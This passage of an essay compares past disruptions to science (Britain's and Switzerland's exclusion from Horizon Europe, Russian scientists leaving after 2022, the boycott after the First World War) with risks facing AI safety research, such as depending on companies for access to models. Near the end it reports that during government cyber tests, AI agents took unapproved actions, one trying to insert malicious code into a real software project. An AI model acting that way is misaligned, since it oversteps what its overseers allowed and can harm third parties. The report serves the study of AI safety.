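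Small payments may help to rebuild contacts. In 2024 the British government funded a scheme for British and French researchers to prepare joint proposals. Coventry University and the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) took part, and in 2025 they and other partners won €2 million to study pollution from hydrogen equipment. The CEA coordinates the project.

### Switzerland's exclusion

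Switzerland lost its place at the same time, also because of a wider political dispute. In May 2021 its government abandoned talks on a general treaty with the EU, and the EU then refused to associate it to Horizon Europe. The EU had restricted Swiss participation once before, limiting the country to partial association until the end of 2016 after a Swiss referendum on immigration in 2014.

The Swiss government also paid its researchers' costs in EU consortia. But Swiss institutions could no longer apply for ERC grants, whereas British ones could, because the EU still expected Britain to join. The Swiss National Science Foundation therefore had to run its own competitions. Its grants replaced the money, but the winners had not competed against researchers from the rest of Europe.

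Switzerland returned to Horizon Europe in stages. After new negotiations began in 2024, the EU let Swiss researchers apply for some ERC grants that year and for nearly all of the program in 2025. The two sides signed the association agreement only in November 2025, but it applied from the start of that year. Letting researchers apply before the agreement was signed saved them most of another year of waiting.

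### What happens in 2028

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Horizon Europe program to follow the current one, with a budget of €175 billion for 2028–2034, but the European Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on it. University groups were already protesting against plans to cut its funding in June 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *EU would ‘regret’ Horizon Europe budget cuts ‘for years’* (2026).

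Britain has not yet secured a place. In discussions recorded by the European Commission, British officials were enthusiastic about talks on taking part, provided that Britain got fair access from the outset and good value for its taxpayers. They also warned about restrictions on access and any long gap between programs. In Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026), the Russell Group and its German counterpart, U15, urge the EU to open the program to all "trusted partners".

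The Parliament has proposed a "Trusted Partner" status for associated countries. Science Europe, a group of research organizations, welcomes the idea in its *FP10 Position on Novel Association* but argues that it does not fully deal with the slow procedure for joining. It wants countries with a long record in the program to be eligible for all calls by default and to join faster. Otherwise, Britain could miss the start of the next program too, even without a political dispute. The government could cover the funding by bringing back its guarantee, but consortia preparing for the first deadlines would again have to decide whether to risk including a British partner.

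## From 2022: Russian scientists abroad and broken collaborations

While Britain was outside Horizon Europe, its scientists could still work freely with Americans and Asians, and with most Europeans. Russian science lost far more after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Within months, Western governments, universities and publishers cut most ties with Russian institutions, and thousands of researchers left Russia.

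### How many researchers left

Estimates of how many scientists have left Russia range from a few hundred to 60,000, mostly because they count different people. One study compared staff lists on university websites before and after the invasion and found 270 scholars who had left, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *About 2,500 scientists left Russia since start of full-scale war* (2024). That count excludes scholars at universities outside the study.

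Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, estimated that at least 2,500 scholars left Russia in the first two years of the war. It used ORCID, a registry in which researchers keep their own career records. Researchers often wait six to twelve months before updating these records, so the estimate was probably too low. The Moscow Times' *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (2024) divides the 2,500 into 1,600 who had moved to a foreign employer and 900 who had dropped their Russian employer and listed another country of residence. Judging by Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024), 30% of job changes took people abroad, up from 10% before the war. The Moscow Times article wrongly gives this 30% as the share of registered scholars who had moved out.

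Addresses on published papers cover more people. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) assigns each researcher in the Scopus database to the country that appears most often on their papers. By this measure, Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. Russia had 338,900 researchers in early 2024, according to official figures in Litnarovych's *Russia Faces Talent Drain as War and Repression Drive Scientists Abroad*. A loss of 0.8% of that number would be about 2,700 people a year, or 8,100 over three years. This is a rough estimate, because some officially counted researchers do not publish in journals that Scopus covers. The official count alone cannot show how many researchers emigrated, because it also falls when researchers retire or take other jobs in Russia.

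Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, reports a higher figure, more than 5,500 departures in 2023 alone, and calls the method conservative. But it is hard to tell who these people are, because Ding counts scholars who published from Russia before 2014 and whose papers since then all have foreign addresses. Taken literally, that leaves out anyone who worked in Moscow until 2022 and published a paper there in 2018. Ding also finds that the number of scholars publishing within Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023, but many of them may simply not have published that year.

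The least believable number comes from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, a party to the war. Its *Scientists Are Fleeing russia Like in the 1990s* (2025) claims that over 60,000 researchers left in six years, but also that Russia loses about 1% of its scientists a year. Russia has about 340,000 researchers, so losing 1% a year for six years would be only about 20,000.

The best estimate of how many researchers left Russia is probably 6,000 to 10,000. Orlova (2026) takes this range from sociologists' preliminary estimates in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*. Orlova heads T-invariant, a news outlet for Russian scientists at home and abroad. That is 2–3% of Russia's researchers, far fewer than left in the 1990s, and some of them have since gone back. But the losses were concentrated, and in some laboratories at top universities about 30%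 of the staff changed affiliation. If those laboratories lost their best people, evidence from Germany after 1933 suggests that the damage could last for decades.

### Who left, and where they went

Physics and astronomy, computer science, and mathematics lost the most people, according to Lovakov, while dentistry and the health professions lost relatively few. Ages are harder to establish because counts based on papers tend to miss young researchers. Ding's method excludes anyone who had not published by 2014, and no such count includes a doctoral student who left before publishing.

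Surveys of emigrants record why people say they left, but can't establish how many did. In one survey, the main reason was a "difficult psychological situation", followed by the threat of political persecution, according to Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers fleeing*.

Lovakov finds that most emigrants went to established centers such as Germany, the United States and Switzerland, but that Armenia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also became important. Migration to China and India did not rise significantly. Ding lists China among the main destinations, but Ding's list covers departures since 2014, so both could be right if China had been taking a steady number of Russians throughout that period.

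Leaving Russia did not guarantee an academic career. In *The great Russian brain drain* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023), a historian who moved from Moscow to Israel in March 2022 said it was almost impossible to fit into a new academic system after arriving with thousands of others. Ding finds that in most host countries, Russian emigrants became less likely to be the first or last author of a paper, the positions that usually go to the person who did most of the work and the head of the group. Larger teams may explain part of this, since a paper with more authors has more people in the middle. But the change is also what one would expect if people who had led a group in Russia had to join someone else's.

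### What kept exiles from working

Many emigrants had trouble with visas. DW's *Reports* (2024) describes a scientist who applied for an American visa with his wife. Two years later, the United States admitted her and refused him. It apparently also refused a scientist who had worked in Germany for more than 15 years, because of a risk of scientific espionage. Germany offered humanitarian visas to people facing persecution in Russia, but in 2025 it suspended them except in urgent cases. According to The Insider, aid groups estimated that about 300 applicants were stuck, including about 50 whose visas Germany had already approved. Not all of them were scientists, but a scientist facing arrest would have needed the same visa.

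Those who reached a Western university could still face export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. German universities check staff, visitors and research partners from certain countries, and have begun checking students too. The University of Bonn blocked 65 Russian students from computing courses, according to T-invariant's *By the Color of Their Passport* (2025). *The Passport Black Mark*, also from T-invariant, says such restrictions drive Russian scientists to China, which Western governments presumably don't want.

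Some also had trouble accessing their money. German banks froze the accounts of Russians, including people who had lived and worked in Germany for many years, and asked for more proof of residence, according to United24 Media's *German Banks Freeze Russian Clients’ Accounts Citing Sanctions and Money Laundering Risks*.

The Russian government made things worse by declaring foreign organizations "undesirable", which bans them from Russia. Anyone in Russia who shares such an organization's material can be fined, and anyone who works for it or gives it money can go to prison for up to five years. By May 2026 the banned organizations included at least 18 Western universities, alliances and academic programs, including Stanford, Yale and Berkeley. A Russian who takes a job at one of these universities may be unable to go home safely.

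The law also affects groups that connect scientists abroad. In March 2026 Russia listed the Russian-American Science Association, whose members are Russian-speaking scientists in the United States. An activist told The Moscow Times (*Admission is now a one way ticket*, 2026) that this hurt Russian science more than the listing of Berkeley on the same day. That is plausible, because emigrants in such a network are the most likely to keep working with colleagues in Russia.

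### What the West cut off

Germany acted first. On the day of the invasion, its main scientific organizations agreed to end institutional contacts with Russia and stop awarding scholarships for study there, but they did not ban individuals. DAAD, the German academic exchange service, said in 2026 that about 10,500 Russian students remained enrolled in Germany and that Russians could still apply for its scholarships, for example from third countries. Russia declared DAAD an undesirable organization that February, so DAAD had to close its Moscow office and stop selecting scholars in Russia.

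The European Commission suspended research cooperation with Russia in March 2022, when Russian organizations were taking part in 86 projects. In April it excluded Russian state bodies from the EU's programs. In June the White House told federal agencies to wind down cooperation with Russian state research institutions. The US Treasury then sanctioned two leading technical universities, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and Skoltech, which was founded in partnership with MIT.

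CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024. It exempted the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because that institute is an intergovernmental organization with its own agreement. Physicists there had worked with CERN since the 1950s, according to the essay *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023). Russian physicists' access to CERN therefore came to depend on their employer, regardless of their views on the war.

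Germany also switched off eROSITA, its X-ray telescope on the Russian spacecraft Spektr-RG. The telescope was already in orbit, so German astronomers could not move it to another spacecraft.

About 15 large publishers stopped selling to Russian and Belarusian research organizations in March 2022, and Russian institutions soon lost access to Web of Science and Scopus, the main databases for finding papers. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that the country had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based research, a figure that excludes research anyone can read for free.

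### The missing half of the Arctic

Russia has about half of the Arctic's land, and climate scientists elsewhere lost most of their access to measurements there. In *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change*, López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this loss biases data on the Arctic as a whole. They took 60 sites, 17 of them in Russia, from INTERACT, the largest network of Arctic research stations. They then used eight climate models to compare conditions at these sites with those across the whole Arctic for eight variables, including temperature, snow depth and soil carbon.

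Their measure of bias is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, one for the region and one for the stations. Suppose that 30% of Arctic land gets less than 300 millimeters of rain and snow a year, but only 10% of the stations are in such dry places. The gap at 300 millimeters is then 0.2. The bias is the largest such gap across all amounts of precipitation, and it is zero if the stations represent the region perfectly.

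The network was biased even with the Russian stations, because its stations tend to be in warmer, wetter places with less vegetation and soil carbon. Excluding the Russian stations increased the bias for almost every variable. For precipitation and vegetation, the increase was about as large as the change the models project by the end of the century under very high emissions. Someone who compared an old average from all 60 stations with a new one from the remaining 43 could therefore mistake the loss of the Russian stations for decades of climate change.

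Researchers can avoid that mistake by using the same stations throughout, but they still lack ground measurements from Siberia's forests and much of its thawing permafrost. Satellites can fill only part of the gap. The study relies on models rather than measurements, so its exact figures are uncertain. If Russian scientists keep the stations running, they may be able to share the missing years of data later.

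### The boycott after the First World War

The best evidence on the effects of a scientific boycott comes from the break between the Allies and the Central Powers, which began with the war in 1914 and continued as a boycott until 1926. Iaria and colleagues measured how badly it interrupted the flow of research from the dates that Harvard's librarians had stamped on incoming journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in 1923. Organizers barred German scientists from every international conference in 1919 and from about half as late as 1925.

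The share of scientists' references that went to recent work from the other side also fell by about 85%, relative to work from their own country. This was probably because they did not know about the new papers, not because of hostility, since they went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before.

To estimate the effect on output, the study followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, its equation is

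papers(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × after(t) × reliance(i) + e(i, t)

This equation works like the one for American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse, with β in place of θ and reliance(i) in place of overlap with Soviet research. Here, reliance(i) is the share of prewar references in scientist i's field and country that went to the best research from the enemy side.

American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany. About 32% of their references to leading research were to work from the Central Powers, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost the most. Those who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930.

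The war could explain some of this, since it took away students and diverted scientists into weapons work. However, the results hold when the study excludes chemists, who did most of that work, and when it accounts for each country's war deaths. The boycott is harder to separate from the war that preceded it, so the fall of a third should not be attributed to the boycott alone.

### What changes when papers are online

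In May 2022 Waldinger, who co-wrote the study, warned in LMU's *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved* (2022) that a boycott of Russian scientists could slow scientific progress as a whole for a long time. But a physicist in Moscow no longer has to wait 500 days for a German journal, because physicists and mathematicians post many of their papers online for free and a colleague abroad can email the rest. Iaria and colleagues note that the main difficulty with access is now finding the best research among millions of papers.

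That burden may still be greater for isolated scientists, who hear less about which results matter. Papers also can't replace laboratory visits, as the Glasgow physicists found with Moscow's sapphire measurements. Nor can they replace equipment. Ding finds that the output of scholars who stayed in Russia fell in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, which all need instruments. That fits a shortage of equipment better than a shortage of papers, though Ding does not claim to have shown the cause.

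The losses are also more one-sided now. Before 1914, scientists in Germany had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies were cutting themselves off from the leading country in several fields. Russia has no such position today. Its isolation probably harms Western science little on average, but a lot in areas where only Russia can supply what researchers need, such as access to Siberia.

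### New partners in Asia

Russia can still collaborate with China and India, whereas the Central Powers had few alternative partners. Ganguli and MacGarvie note that a growing share of Russia's international papers have Chinese or Indian coauthors, while the shares with American and German coauthors have fallen. Orlova finds that 22% of Russia's international papers have Chinese coauthors, more than for any other country. Only about a quarter of Russian papers in 2023 had a foreign coauthor, so if that proportion has held, about one Russian paper in 18 has a Chinese coauthor.

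The shift began before the invasion. Ding finds that, among scholars who stayed in Russia, the share of collaborations with Western and Northern Europe fell from 41% in 2013 to 35% in 2021, and then to 30% in 2023. The decline sped up from about 0.7 percentage points a year to 2.5 points a year after 2021.

China now gives Russian scientists experimental facilities, equipment and joint grants. Skoltech received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022 and by 2026 had more than 15 agreements with Chinese institutions. Orlova concludes that sanctions have not weakened Russian natural science and technology. This is hard to reconcile with the declines Ding found in experimental physics, and a count of agreements does not measure how much research they produce. Orlova's conclusion that the social sciences and humanities suffered most is more convincing. By 2024, leading Russian universities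 had closed or suspended over 90% of their joint degree programs with Western universities, mostly in economics, law and international relations, and few Russian sociologists or historians still worked with Western colleagues.

### Whether to boycott

European governments disagreed from the start about how far to cut scientific ties with Russia. Social Science Space (2022) describes Germany as favoring a radical break, while Britain, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium preferred to keep limited contacts.

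Many Ukrainian scientists called for a complete boycott. They argued that Russian universities and institutes belong to the state waging the war, that their research helps its army, and that normal cooperation makes these institutions look respectable. Several dozen Russian university rectors strengthened this case by signing a letter in support of the invasion. Ukraine itself had lost almost 20% of its top scientists, and about 15% of those who stayed had left research, according to a survey of 2,559 researchers reported in Research Professional News' *Remaining researchers are leaving the profession in droves*.

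Opponents of the sanctions point out that scientists cooperated across the Iron Curtain during the Cold War, and that more than 9,000 Russian scientists signed an open letter against the invasion. Some Western partners banned even joint papers and conferences. The Science4Peace Forum, a group of physicists who object to these measures, told Nordic Life Science (*Scientists promoting peace*) that young Russians who are shut out of fundamental research may end up working for the military. Its other argument, that sanctions did not end the killing, is weaker, because hardly anyone expected a scientific boycott to do that alone. It would be fairer to judge the sanctions by whether they slowed Russian weapons research, but there is no good public evidence on that.

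Cutting ties with institutions but not individuals works fairly well for a mathematician, who can still write a paper with a colleague abroad by email. It helps an experimental physicist much less, because the physicist's institute has to sign contracts and import equipment. Sanctions on institutions can also restrict individuals. By April 2026 at least one Western government had put 55 Russian research and educational organizations on its sanctions list, and Orlova says that a listing rules out publishing with their staff. Since 2025 Russia has also required its security service's approval before foreigners can take part in certain kinds of research.

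Orlova recommends aiming sanctions at people and institutions that directly support the war, while helping threatened researchers leave and keeping in touch with those who can't. Under this policy, scientists could still share temperature and snow measurements from Siberia, which are of little use to the Russian army. The policy would be harder to apply to a physics institute that does both basic research and weapons work, because outsiders often can't tell which laboratory will use a new instrument.

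## What carries over to AI safety research

Western sanctions probably did more harm to Russian physicists who needed foreign equipment than to mathematicians, who could work with colleagues by email. Similarly, some AI safety research needs only people and time, but some needs the most capable AI models, and a few companies decide who may study those.

### Where the researchers, money and computers are

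Nobody has a reliable count of AI safety researchers. About 1,100 people probably worked full time at organizations devoted to the subject in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and the rest on policy and advocacy. This estimate leaves out many academics who work on safety without calling it that.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts the figure at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. All four companies are American-owned, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

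A little over 500 people did technical safety research outside these companies in 2025. If both figures are about right, the four companies employ roughly two-fifths of technical safety researchers. The figures come from different years and are based on different definitions of safety work, so the true share could easily be a third or a half.

Published papers show a similar pattern. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting credit for joint papers among the institutions involved. It credits 438 papers to universities and 255 (37%) to companies. The companies' papers were mostly about model testing and alignment (getting models to behave as intended). Companies can keep results to themselves, so their share of all the work is probably higher.

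China also publishes a lot. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, selected conferences accepted 812 Chinese papers on "responsible AI" in 2025 and 394 American ones, compared with 322 Chinese and 788 American papers the year before. Responsible AI is a broad category that includes bias, so these counts are weak evidence about research on severe risks.

AI companies pay for their own safety teams. The largest private funder outside these companies has for years been Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The British government pays for the AI Security Institute, which also gives grants. Safety work gets very little money compared with AI as a whole. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, $218 billion of it in California, according to The Next Web (2026).

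Frontier models and computing power are even more concentrated than people. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, while press reports of the same index in April gave 50 and 30. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power from AI chips since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use.

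That still leaves about 18% in other countries. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. If the 18% applies to that total, other countries have the equivalent of about 3.6 million. Giving a thousand safety researchers ten chips each would take about 0.3% of that. Those 10,000 chips would be too few to train a frontier model but enough for many smaller experiments.

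### New names and missions for the government institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

In 2025 both governments changed their institutes' missions. In February Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, as ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* reports, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, according to Fortune (2025). In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus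 on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

Neither government closed its institute, and testing continued. From May to August 2025, OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute test the company's safeguards against biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute materials including unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and internal policy guidance. The institute credits this kind of access, and its work with the American center, for the quality of its evaluations.

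This political shock was mild compared with a purge, and it would hardly show up in a count of staff or tests. The institutes could still do research, but they lost some of their freedom to choose what to study. Someone who studied AI-assisted hacking could presumably carry on as before, while someone who studied bias in models would have had to change subject or leave.

### Which work can move

The table sorts safety research by what it needs. The last column is an inference from those needs, because nobody has yet had to move the field in an emergency.

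| Work | What it needs | Could it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and policy research | People, salaries, a laptop | Yes, within weeks |
| Study of openly released models | The same, plus rented or owned chips | Yes |
| Study of released commercial models | Paid access | Yes, while the company sells to that country |
| Tests of unreleased models | The company's consent and a secure place to test | Only if the company agrees |
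| Training experiments on frontier models | The company's models, code and computers | Hardly at all |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with enough chips can run, examine and modify it. These models are not very far behind the best commercial ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The institute warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that frontier models made later in 2026.

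A researcher in Oslo or Montreal can therefore study a fairly recent model without asking anyone for permission. This access is enough for much of the research on how models work internally, but it is less useful for finding out whether a company's next model is dangerous.

### The British test of OpenAI's models

A body outside the United States can test an American company's model before release if the company agrees, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with an OpenAI model in November 2026. The institute had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to break into. Unlike its earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weak point. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

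In the institute's tests from November 10 to 13, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute finished testing four days before OpenAI published the model's safety documentation, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17, but did not publish its results until December 1.

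In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the median run cost $168 in model usage, so all 12 runs may have cost only about $2,000. Almost any university could afford that, but it could not have run the same test, because the institute used the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The institute notes that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

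The institute can do this work only while companies cooperate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, and lists the lack of a legal power to demand access as a gap in British law. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the minister for AI said in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were all giving the institute early access to their main models, but did not rule out legislation.

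Google DeepMind has promised the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). But the memorandum lasts only 36 months, and because it is not legally binding, the company could withdraw this access at any time.

An outside tester also needs a safe place to run its tests. In July 2026 the institute ran 122 cyber tests with internet access, and the models took unapproved actions in 10 of them. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The institute found no resulting harm, but a smaller group that took over this work in a hurry might be less careful or less lucky.

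### How the historical responses would work

**Relocation** would best suit researchers who need few resources. A theorist needs a visa, a salary and some colleagues, and London already offers all three. A safety researcher who leaves an American company brings know-how about training and testing large models, but has to leave the models and code behind and is probably bound by a confidentiality agreement. The company could instead open a safety team abroad, though a US government order to the company would presumably apply to that team too.

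British scientists who worked on the atomic bomb lost access to their own reports when their American hosts changed the rules. A safety group in London that relied on American models would face a similar risk, even if it had never moved to America.

Moving frontier computing would take much longer. Companies choose data center sites mainly by how soon they can get power, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive locations. A country that wanted to attract frontier training for safety reasons would have to offer power quickly, and it would still depend on the same chip supply as everyone else. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index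 Report 2026*.

Funders could afford **retention in place** for researchers outside the companies. Paying 600 technical researchers for a year, at an assumed $250,000 each, would cost $150 million, about 0.05% of private investment in American AI in 2025. The money would have to come quickly because, unlike the Soviet scientists whom Soros supported, an AI researcher who loses a grant may get a large offer from a company the same month, and may stop working on safety after taking it.

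**Substitute funders** could therefore replace most of the salaries that a government or foundation stopped paying. This is an advantage over climate science, where nobody could take over NASA's satellites. But a donor cannot buy a company's consent to give access. The British government probably gets that consent partly because it has things companies want, such as security expertise and the power to legislate. A foundation that took over the institute's staff and budget would have neither.

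**Copying** works well for papers, test code, open-weight models and records of past tests, all of which someone should store in more than one country. It fails for much of what matters most, including unreleased training code. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The copies would also become less useful quickly. Like the rescued climate data, they could preserve old results but not produce new ones. Anyone can rerun an old test on a new model, but a test is of little use once every new model passes it. OpenAI's best models passed one such test, Zero Energy, the first time the institute used it.

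**Programs that span countries** would protect some kinds of safety research better than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help a rival's AI industry. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers can reveal secrets, and a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that research on protocols and on ways to verify what others are doing with AI may be particularly suitable for such cooperation.

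Allies could share more than rivals, but a joint program would still need access to models. Governments that control access to a large market have some leverage to get it. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them. A company could respond by keeping a model out of Europe, and the power would help little with models that a company uses only internally. Even so, a company would find it harder to withdraw from the Act's requirements than from a voluntary agreement with one government.

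### Objections to the comparison

Governments or wars caused nearly all the losses in the earlier episodes, but AI safety researchers may have more to fear from their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The same month, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told British MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

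Some of the old responses still apply, because a dismissed researcher needs a new post whoever dismissed them. But the researcher can't regain access to the company's models. Having more of the work outside the companies to begin with would help, just as American medical laboratories with two grants suffered no measurable harm when one was late. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues for something similar, pointing out that cybersecurity specialists work throughout the economy, not only at the firms that build the tools. The comparison is imperfect because a bank's security staff can inspect the bank's own systems, while an outside AI researcher can't inspect an unreleased model without permission. Outside researchers can protect the field's skills and independence, but they can't fully replace a safety team inside OpenAI.

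AI may also advance faster than researchers can relocate. In April 2026, a model for the first time completed the British institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By mid-November, a model had completed the institute's hardest simulation. Central European University began teaching in Vienna about nine months after announcing its move, and the largest gains from the chemists who fled to America came in the 1950s. If the next few years matter most, a field that spent one of them moving might lose its chance to be useful.

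This is a good argument against waiting for a shock and then improvising, but a weaker one against hedges that already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has operated since 2023 and says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, so it could test a new OpenAI model within four days. Theorists could also move in far less than nine months. But even a well-prepared institute may fall behind. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer.

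Spreading researchers out also has drawbacks. *There should be more AI safety hubs* supports new centers but takes seriously the risk that they would do harm by drawing people away from the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and London. New centers also cost money and take up time that people could spend on other work. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* favors dispersal, arguing that AI work is too concentrated in a few American coastal cities. But its argument is about American regions, and moving researchers from California to Iowa would leave them under the same federal government.

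The German evidence suggests a compromise, because doctoral students needed good professors nearby while established scientists mostly needed their coauthors. If AI safety is similar, experienced researchers could work in another country without losing much as long as they kept their collaborators, but beginners should be where there are enough good people to learn from. A field of about a thousand people can more easily support two or three large centers outside the United States, including the existing one in London, than twenty small ones.

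The hardest objection to answer seems to be that AI systems are starting to do the research themselves. In the Zero Energy test, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its test networks. If AI is doing most safety research a few years from now, moving 50 researchers to another country might preserve less of the field's capacity than keeping access to one very good model.

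This is partly right, and it changes which precautions are worth paying for. At present it may even favor small groups abroad, because a few people who can rent a frontier model can do work that once took a larger team. People still have to choose the questions and decide whether to trust the answers, particularly when the AI system doing the research resembles the one under study. But these groups would struggle if AI companies stopped selling them access, whether by choice or on orders from the US government. It would therefore make sense for them to have contracts with more than one company, copies of the best open-weight models, and some chips outside the United States.

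Safety researchers may need to secure AI chips soon. In May 2026, the leading developers did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI expected that Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares might grow rapidly over the next few years. Safety researchers who rent the remaining capacity could then find less of it, at a higher price.
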